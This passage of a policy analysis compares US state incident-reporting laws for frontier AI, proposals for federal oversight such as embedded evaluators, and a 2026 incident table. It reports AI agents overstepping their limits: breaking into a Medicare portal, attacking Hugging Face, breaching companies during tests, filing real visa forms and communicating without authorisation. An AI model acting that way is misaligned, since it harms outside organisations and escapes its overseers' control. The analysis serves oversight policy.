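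The law's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which also covers unauthorised access to weights that causes only property damage. But that definition determines which employees the chapter protects. Those employees can report concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

On the state's form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to, whereas the EU Code requires updates and a final report on the cause.

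Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at one million dollars per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier. The fine for a single late report would be negligible for a company like Google or OpenAI, so the law depends more on such companies wanting to avoid a public lawsuit.

California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but if it breaks them, it violates state law. Because guidance documents qualify, California could in effect make a voluntary federal standard binding on any developer that chose it.

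### New York's shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks and required them to report safety incidents publicly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to National Law Review. The amendment replaced most of the act with text close to California's, dropped the ban on releases and made incident reports confidential. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also narrowed the definition of large developers by basing it on revenue instead of computing power.

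Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the incident deadline a marked departure from California's. Under the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by continuing to investigate.

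New York also has a form of registration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement names the company's main owners and three people whom officials can contact, but it doesn't describe any model. Large developers also share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law and can write detailed rules under it.

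A developer needs that office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California it only has to specify a "reasonable" schedule.

### Independent audits in Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law mostly follows the other two but, unlike them, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

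The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for ensuring compliance. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology supplier, adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them.

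The audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so its value depends on what the framework promises. If the framework commits the developer to testing every model for hacking skill before launch, the auditor can establish whether it ran the tests. But an auditor who thinks the tests were too easy may have no breach to report, because the law leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

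| Term | California SB 53 (AGORA) | New York RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | Illinois SB 315 (Latham & Watkins, Carahsoft, LegiScan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |
| **Revenue of a large developer** | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| **Incident report** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning of it |
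| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **Summaries on internal use** | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Quarterly, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Periodic |
| **Registration** | None | Disclosure statement and share of costs | Disclosure statement and fees |
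| **Independent audit** | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Law firms also disagree about when the duty to publish a report with each new model starts. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, reports that it starts in 2028 as well.

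Suppose that Alder, the fictional developer, loses control of a model running a chemical plant's equipment, and a leak injures two workers. On 1 March 2027, its engineers see logs indicating that the loss of control probably caused the leak, and on 9 March they confirm it. Alder's report is due in New York on 4 March. In California, Alder could argue that it only "discovered" the incident on 9 March, which would give it until 24 March. If the leak still endangers people's lives when Alder discovers the cause, Alder has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority in any of the three states.

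Alder can meet all three states' deadlines by filing within the shortest one, 72 hours. California's 15-day deadline will then matter mainly to developers that the New York and Illinois laws don't cover.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

Very little of what California has received is public. By early December 2026 the state had published no summary of incidents and appeared to have brought no public enforcement case. The law exempts the reports from records requests. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the information in them.

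Even that report may be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, this could mean that nothing serious happened, that what happened fell outside the definition, or that companies didn't report it.

The frameworks that large developers publish are easier to find, but they are weak evidence of the law's effect because the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53. The legislature also complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law adds a way to enforce the frameworks, but nobody will know how much difference that makes until the attorney general uses it or a company changes its conduct to avoid enforcement.

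Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest study so far of the law's implementation, *Trust but Verify*, for the Carnegie Endowment. They consider SB 53 a critical first step because policymakers need evidence about AI's risks before they can write better rules. But they treat basic questions as still open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.

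Some groups that usually distrust regulation approve of the law's design. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment, while technical requirements or approvals before release would close it off. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both groups are judging the law's text, since neither knows much more than the public about how companies are complying.

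*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues the opposite. It points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

California has since begun to fill this gap. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law that creates a framework for independent AI audits and another that sets up a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These laws set standards for audits, whereas Illinois requires developers to pay for one. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended further legislation,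 including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

### Attempts to override state law

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 was still in force a year after the order.

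CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the administration's opposition to concern that overregulation will hold back AI development. Another, practical argument for one national rule is that every state that legislates adds its own forms and deadlines. This burden is small for incident reports, since a company can send much the same account to each office. It would grow if states began to require different tests or safeguards, which these three don't.

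In June 2026, a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act revived the proposal to pre-empt state laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that most of the complaints he saw were aimed at people who had raised concerns about the bill's pre-emption clauses. In a proposal from the same week, OpenAI asked Congress to override "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" and replace them with a national framework similar to the Illinois law.

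The terms of a federal law matter more than whether it overrides state laws. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms and forbade anything stricter, developers would no longer face New York's 72-hour deadline or the Illinois audits. If it adopted the Illinois terms, the Illinois duties would apply nationwide.

### Proposals for a federal duty

OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. This would fix the main weakness of the present testing agreements, which is that a developer can decline them. Mowshowitz records the objection that the blueprint doesn't make clear what should happen if a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to release. He also quotes Dean Ball, the policy analyst who advised the Carnegie study and had joined OpenAI by November. Ball thought the plan reasonable because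 a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests is less likely to turn into a licensing office.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would go beyond reporting duties and let the government halt a model under narrow conditions. The draft, which Politico obtained in the autumn of 2026, would require an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order the halt. Independent evaluators would determine whether the conditions existed. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the threshold lax and says there is a conflict of interest, because developers might pay the evaluators' salaries.

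Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline on 30 November. He called for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. These measures would give officials information from the months that SB 53 largely misses. His plan also includes the power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development isn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

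In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a reporting duty aimed at this same stage of development. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Clayton's task force was considering mandatory incident reports at the time, but a model could speed up work on its successor without causing an incident, and officials might learn of the faster development only after the successor was finished.

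Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the government and the public to see more of this work. They are unsure whether AI development should slow down and worry that officials would manage a slowdown badly. They still favour transparency because officials will need it if automated research turns out to be dangerous, and it has few downsides if it doesn't. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), considers the danger urgent enough for Congress to set up a special committee of both chambers.

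Developers could object that the way they use AI in research is among their most valuable trade secrets and a leak would help competitors. Confidential filing, which all three state laws already provide for internal-use reports, would partly address this concern. Deciding what companies should measure is harder. The share of code a model writes is easy to measure but shows little about whether people still choose the experiments and understand the results. Officials would learn more from a description of who makes those decisions.

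## The case for a fixed duty with adjustable detail

Legislators can create a duty to report before settling what companies should measure. For example, they could require every large developer to report on how it uses AI in its own research, and let an agency choose the measures and replace them when they stop being informative. Supporters of a mixed arrangement would treat most information sharing this way.

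The best argument for this approach is that advocates of flexible and fixed arrangements are right about different terms. Advocates of flexibility have good evidence that nobody can list the right tests in advance, and a list of hacking tests written in 2026 will probably be useless by 2030. But whether a developer must report a break-in, and how soon, hardly depends on how its models work, so a three-day deadline will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now.

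A legal minimum also changes the negotiation over any further information. Developers can refuse UK AISI altogether, but an institute with a legal right to certain facts could ask for more and still be entitled to those facts if the developer refused.

The duty and the detail are hard to separate when the duty depends on a word such as "serious", because an agency that defines the word decides what companies have to report. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, US judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to state plainly which terms the agency may define and within what limits.

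### What the proposals would fix

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers would have to publish information about their systems, following standards set by policymakers. Outsiders would get the means to check that information, including legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

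The report backs no particular bill and leaves state officials to write the details. It recommends that officials be able to change what a threshold measures as well as the number. If training compute stopped predicting what models can do, raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 operations wouldn't help, but switching to the number of users or a test result might. The report also warns that early design choices shape policy long afterward. That is a reason to doubt that officials will adjust everything the law allows, since companies will have built their procedures around the first version.

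On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The proposed law would require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal also included evaluation "gates" before deployment. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wanted the rules to apply to only a handful of companies and not to restrict open models. As the press reported it, the proposal did not specify which abilities would bring a model under the rules or what would happen to a model that failed at a gate.

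A trigger based on capability is hard to apply because somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. The law would therefore first need a cruder trigger, such as training compute, to identify which developers' models to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar difficulty in OpenAI's June blueprint, which it says "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, officials can't compare developers' test reports until someone has settled on common tests.

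Anthropic's proposals rely more on people inside the company. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Three months later, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These are outside testers with continuing, "employee-like" access to a developer. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. He wanted companies to start before any law passed because legislation is slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level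 access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

A law like this would fix the evaluators' presence and access, but it would still have to specify who chooses them, what they may publish and whether officials see their findings.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's first arrangement of this kind is with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing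 what they cover. Anthropic staff may talk to the team much as they would to a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks companies have since given less than employee-like access, mainly to protect their intellectual property.

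A separate METR study of Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn from internal data. METR spent about 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Nobody could have worked this out from released products alone. But Anthropic removed details of what was causing the speedup. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He feared that the details would help competitors and show others how to go faster.

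That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from a government office legally bound to secrecy. Under the terms CNA describes, METR publishes its findings with redactions, and officials have no right to the full text. A law could give them that right without changing what the public sees.

### Bank examiners

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. Clubic reports that Anthropic makes the same comparison but admits it is imperfect. US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and the largest have examiners on site all year. Examiners grade a bank from 1 to 5 on six components, including its capital and management. The grades and findings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them. A bank can give examiners legally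 privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else.

Each part of this system supports the others. The bank has no reason to bargain over access, because it can't lawfully refuse. It can be frank about bad loans because the examiner won't disclose them to depositors, who might panic and bring the bank down. And it has reason to act on private criticism because the regulator can follow up with a binding order.

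Access doesn't guarantee that officials will act, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had identified.

The right of access should transfer well to AI. There are so few frontier developers that a government could afford a resident team at each. A resident team can follow a new model week by week, whereas an annual inspection would miss it. The team would need to be larger than METR's. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He adds that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established process.

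Grading AI developers the way examiners grade banks would work badly. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required level and its practices with those of thousands of other banks. An AI examiner can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but has no accepted threshold for a safe enough model and only a few other developers for comparison. An arrangement could therefore give examiners the right to see and ask about everything relevant without requiring them to certify a model as safe.

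The case for secrecy is also narrower in AI than in banking. Publishing doubts about a bank can cause the failure people fear, and publishing a working jailbreak can similarly cause harm. But disclosing that a developer skipped its own tests doesn't make its model any more dangerous.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

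The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which can't punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something that went wrong. Analysts may call the reporter for more detail, then remove anything that identifies them and return the part of the form with their name. They add many of the accounts to a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards.

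In return, the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone. When the agency learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them on.

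Voluntary aviation safety reporting works because people who could face penalties can report to NASA, which has no power to impose them. NASA has received more than two million reports, but because people choose whether to file, the totals don't show how often a problem occurs. Airlines must report accidents under separate rules, so the voluntary system can concentrate on near misses.

A similar system could also collect near misses in AI. Pilots can describe an event without first fitting it into a legal definition, and nobody has to agree on a measure of safety beforehand. Anthropic's unfinished visa applications would have suited such a system well.

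Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Removing a name protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but very few companies could have filed a report of several hundred agents breaking into a model repository. Developers would have to rely on a legal limit on how officials use the report.

The FAA's waiver needs changes too. A company running thousands of agents would almost immediately fail the requirement of a clean five-year record, while unlimited waivers would let it report the same failure every month without fixing it. A workable version might waive the fine for an unintended, harmless breach that the company reports promptly, and end the protection if the same failure recurs after the company has had time to fix it. Engineers who report on their own also need protection from their employer, which the waiver doesn't offer.

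The aviation system's main incentive is a waived penalty, but no federal law penalises a developer that shares no information with CAISI. Congress would first have to create a duty to share information and a penalty for breaching it.

The waiver shouldn't stop injured people from suing, and in aviation it doesn't. In a passage quoted by Zvi, Amodei similarly writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

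### Whether a minimum grows into a licence

Advocates of flexibility can object that a small duty to report would grow. Once officials have a legal right to a model's test results, they will share the blame if they see something alarming and let the launch go ahead, so they will want the power to stop it.

The proposals partly support this worry. OpenAI's list includes evaluation gates as well as incident reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June Amodei wanted an agency that could block or withdraw models, similar to FAA inspections of aircraft. In November he kept that power but added "a well-defined administrative process", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

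Keeping reporting voluntary didn't protect developers from licensing. Officials used export law to impose a licence on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when there was no federal duty to report. A reporting statute could bar the agency from using it to delay a launch, as the June executive order does for its own scheme, though a later Congress could remove the bar. Officials who know about a danger would still be under pressure, as they would be under a voluntary agreement.

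Cost is a related complaint. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House say the large developers want rules that protect their dominance and burden smaller competitors. The state laws' revenue thresholds are meant to spare those competitors, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether the thresholds free them from higher compliance costs. A short list of duties for the few companies at the frontier would address most of this complaint, though it would not help a startup whose large customers ask for the same paperwork.

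### Who controls the adjustable detail

Advocates of fixed rules fear that companies will use the technical details to weaken duties that the legislature imposed on them. Companies follow the wording of the reporting templates they have to fill in, but few voters do. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, cites an investigation by two campaign groups which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon shaped the EU's Code of Practice and left it much weaker. The changes he mentions concern copyright and discrimination, so they are poor evidence about the incident deadlines, which the Code still sets in days. They do show that companies put effort into influencing the details.

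A company can also comply with only the letter of a duty. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real safety policy. He doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined developer from gaming it. Resident examiners would help because they could compare the report with what staff do.

Legislators could let officials tighten the details but never loosen them. That would reassure advocates of fixed rules but confirm the fear among advocates of flexible rules that duties only grow. It might be better to require the agency to publish each change with its reasons and the companies' comments, and to have each change expire after two years unless the agency renews it. The statutory minimum would stay in force throughout. Companies could still lobby for changes, but they would have to do so publicly and persuade the agency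 again every two years.

### One complete arrangement

The table sketches a US version that combines the bank examiner's access with the aviation system's protection for near misses.

| Term | Fixed by the statute | Adjustable by officials |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training above a compute threshold, or designation after a capability test | The threshold, the measure behind it and the tests |
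| **Content** | Notice of training, dangerous new abilities, internal use, incidents; access for resident examiners to models, records and staff | Test methods, forms, and the list of abilities that count as dangerous |
| **Timing** | Notice before training; three days for a dangerous ability or an incident; ten days for a near miss; quarterly reports on internal use | Longer deadlines for minor events |
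| **Recipient** | One civilian testing agency; a separate body without enforcement powers for near misses and employees' reports | Which specialists in other agencies see a report, with a log of who has read it |
| **Permitted use** | Assessing risks and warning others; no use in purchasing decisions; no use of near-miss reports to impose fines, except for crimes or repeated failures | What the agency publishes, and when |
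| **Consequence** | Fines for silence or false statements; a waiver for prompt reports of unintended, harmless breaches; no power under this law to delay a launch | Follow-up questions and further tests |

This would have changed most of the year for Alder, the fictional developer. Officials would have had notice before training began in January. When Alder's testers discovered in May that the model could exploit software flaws unaided, Alder would have had three days to report it if that ability was on the agency's list. If it wasn't, the resident examiners could still have heard about it from the testers and told the agency, which could have added it. The examiners would also have seen engineers use the model to help build its successor in June, before the quarterly report was due. In October, when the customer's agent entered a supplier's network and harmed no one, Alder would have had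 ten days to describe the event to the neutral body, which could have warned other developers without passing the report to anyone who could fine Alder.

If Alder had kept its training run just below the threshold, it would have had no resident examiners and no duty to report. Officials could still have designated the model, but only after hearing about it from someone else and persuading Alder to let them test it.

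## Do developers tell governments what matters without a legal duty?

A legal duty to report adds little if developers would tell officials the same facts anyway. Supporters of flexible arrangements think they mostly would, because a company that deals with the same officials every year has a reputation to protect, and officials will become suspicious if it stops sharing. Supporters of fixed rules expect companies to share what is harmless or flattering and withhold the rest. The think tank CNAS (2025) is closer to the second view, warning that voluntary information sharing with the US government already faces hurdles and will probably not be enough as companies have more to lose from openness.

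### Why silence might give a company away

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than its buyers do. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, each argued that buyers could learn the truth without a law requiring disclosure. Economists call this argument "unravelling".

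Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows how risky it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and that developers are spread evenly along the scale. Each can show officials its result or keep it private, but can't fake it. The riskier officials believe a model to be, the more scrutiny and fewer contracts they give its developer, so every developer wants them to believe its model's risk is low.

If nobody discloses, officials can only assume that each developer's risk is the average, 0.5. Every developer below 0.5 therefore does better by disclosing its result. Officials then know that the remaining developers lie between 0.5 and 1, so they assume 0.75, and those below 0.75 now want to disclose too. The assumed risk of the silent group rises to 0.875, then to about 0.94, and keeps rising until only the riskiest developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. Officials thus learn every developer's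 result without requiring disclosure.

The argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the developer, officials know that every developer has a result, and officials think worse of those who stay silent. But a developer that discloses has to prepare the material, may leak secrets to competitors, and may provoke the government into restricting its product.

Let the cost of disclosing be 0.1, on the same scale as the risk. A developer that discloses a risk of 0.7 then loses 0.8 in total. Call the level above which developers stay silent *t*. The silent developers are spread evenly between *t* and 1, so officials assume they have a risk of (1 + *t*)/2. A developer exactly at *t* loses the same either way, which gives

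*t* + 0.1 = (1 + *t*)/2, and therefore *t* = 0.8.

The riskiest fifth of developers, those with a risk level above 0.8, stay silent. Officials assume that each of them is at 0.9, so a developer would lose 0.9 by staying silent. A developer at 0.75 discloses because it would lose only 0.85 by doing so, but one at 0.85 stays silent because it would lose 0.95 by disclosing.

With a cost of *c*, the cutoff is 1 − 2*c*. If the cost doubles to 0.2, the riskiest two-fifths of developers do not disclose, and at 0.5 nobody does. If CNAS is right that openness is becoming more costly, the model predicts that the most dangerous developers will stop sharing first.

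Officials are right that the silent fifth averages 0.9, but they can't tell a developer at 0.81 from one at 0.99. They also don't learn whether the danger is hacking or biological weapons, so they don't know what to defend against. A fine of 0.1 for silence would cancel the cost of disclosure, and everyone would disclose again, provided officials could tell who had something to disclose.

### When officials can't tell whether there is anything to disclose

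Suppose again that disclosure is free, but one developer in four hasn't run the test. Officials can't distinguish it from a developer that ran the test and is hiding a bad result. Developers that have tested now stay silent if their risk is above two-thirds. Half of the silent developers haven't run the test and have an average risk of 0.5, while the other half are hiding results that average 0.83. Officials assume a risk of about 0.67 for all of them, so a developer that knows its model's risk is 0.9 looks safer if it stays silent.

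A law that requires developers to report results but not to run tests could make this worse. In the example, a developer that can hide a bad result expects officials to assume an average risk of 0.44 if it tests and 0.67 if it doesn't. If it had to report every result, and officials knew that everyone complied, both figures would be 0.5. The developer would then have no reason to pay for the test unless it wanted the result for itself. California's summaries on internal use have this weakness because they cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to make.

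The unravelling argument is weakest for incidents. Most developers have no serious incident to report in most weeks, so a company's silence is almost no evidence that it is hiding one. The company may also not know that an incident has happened.

### What developers promise in writing

Companies' published safety frameworks are one source of evidence on what they intend to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compares twelve of them with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One or two researchers scored each framework first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Frameworks scored higher for saying that a company "will" do something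 than for saying that it "may".

The twelve frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The framework quoted near the beginning, whose developer will "aim to share relevant information", scored 50% on sharing information with governments, which on the study's scale means a structured approach with important gaps. The median overall governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best governance practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 75%. Companies could therefore make firmer promises, since some competitor has already made each one.

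Much of the wording leaves decisions open. Companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's framework has provisions that "may be updated if deemed necessary". Many set their limits with words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that has promised to share what it considers appropriate can keep that promise without sharing anything.

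The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers material that no framework obliged them to share. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to publishing evaluation results. A draft of that framework had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final version, published a month after the model, left them out. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study is good evidence that officials can't rely on these promises, but weaker evidence that companies withhold information.

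The researchers could assess only companies that had published a framework. Eighteen of the companies they discuss promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, but six of them, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, hadn't done so by the time of the assessment. If the unravelling argument were right about how much silence harms a company, those six would have had a strong reason to publish something.

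### Five incidents and their dates

Several developers' agents entered or misused outside systems in 2026. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. It retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released in November.

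The attack on Hugging Face was larger. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) records when each company publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models gained access to three organisations during tests in environments supplied by a contractor, Irregular. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in a test run by the same contractor, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In the least harmful of the five cases, Anthropic's agents submitted visa forms to the US State Department. The department processed none of them and said its systems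 were intact, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026).

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare portal (OpenAI)** | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| **Hugging Face (OpenAI)** | 11–13 July | 20 July | European Commission by 7 September; no public date for the United States | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
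| **Three organisations (Anthropic)** | From April | 24 July | No public date | 30 July |
| **Three companies (Google)** | May | Late July | US authorities by 18 September; exact date not public | 18 September |
| **Visa forms (Anthropic)** | May and August | Late September | Super Intelligence Force on 9 October; no public date for the State Department | 9 October |

The Medicare breach happened on 19 June in Australian time. The Commission's date in the second row is the day it confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, which Euractiv says concerned Hugging Face. Earlier, in late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents communicating without authorisation but didn't escalate the matter, according to a letter from Casar (2026).

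The dates when governments learned of an incident are the hardest to find. In August, Casar asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and whether it had told any government body. On 2 September, he complained that the company hadn't addressed the question. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Google told the press it had notified federal authorities, but press accounts give no date. Without these dates, outsiders can't tell whether officials learned of the incidents privately or from the news.

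### Whether the laws would have covered them

The next table applies the incident definitions in the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to the same five cases. No authority has published a ruling on any of the cases. Each date is when a report would have been due if the incident counted, counting from when the developer knew of it. The EU column assumes that harm outside Europe counts. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so its dates are hypothetical.

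| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, not yet in force |
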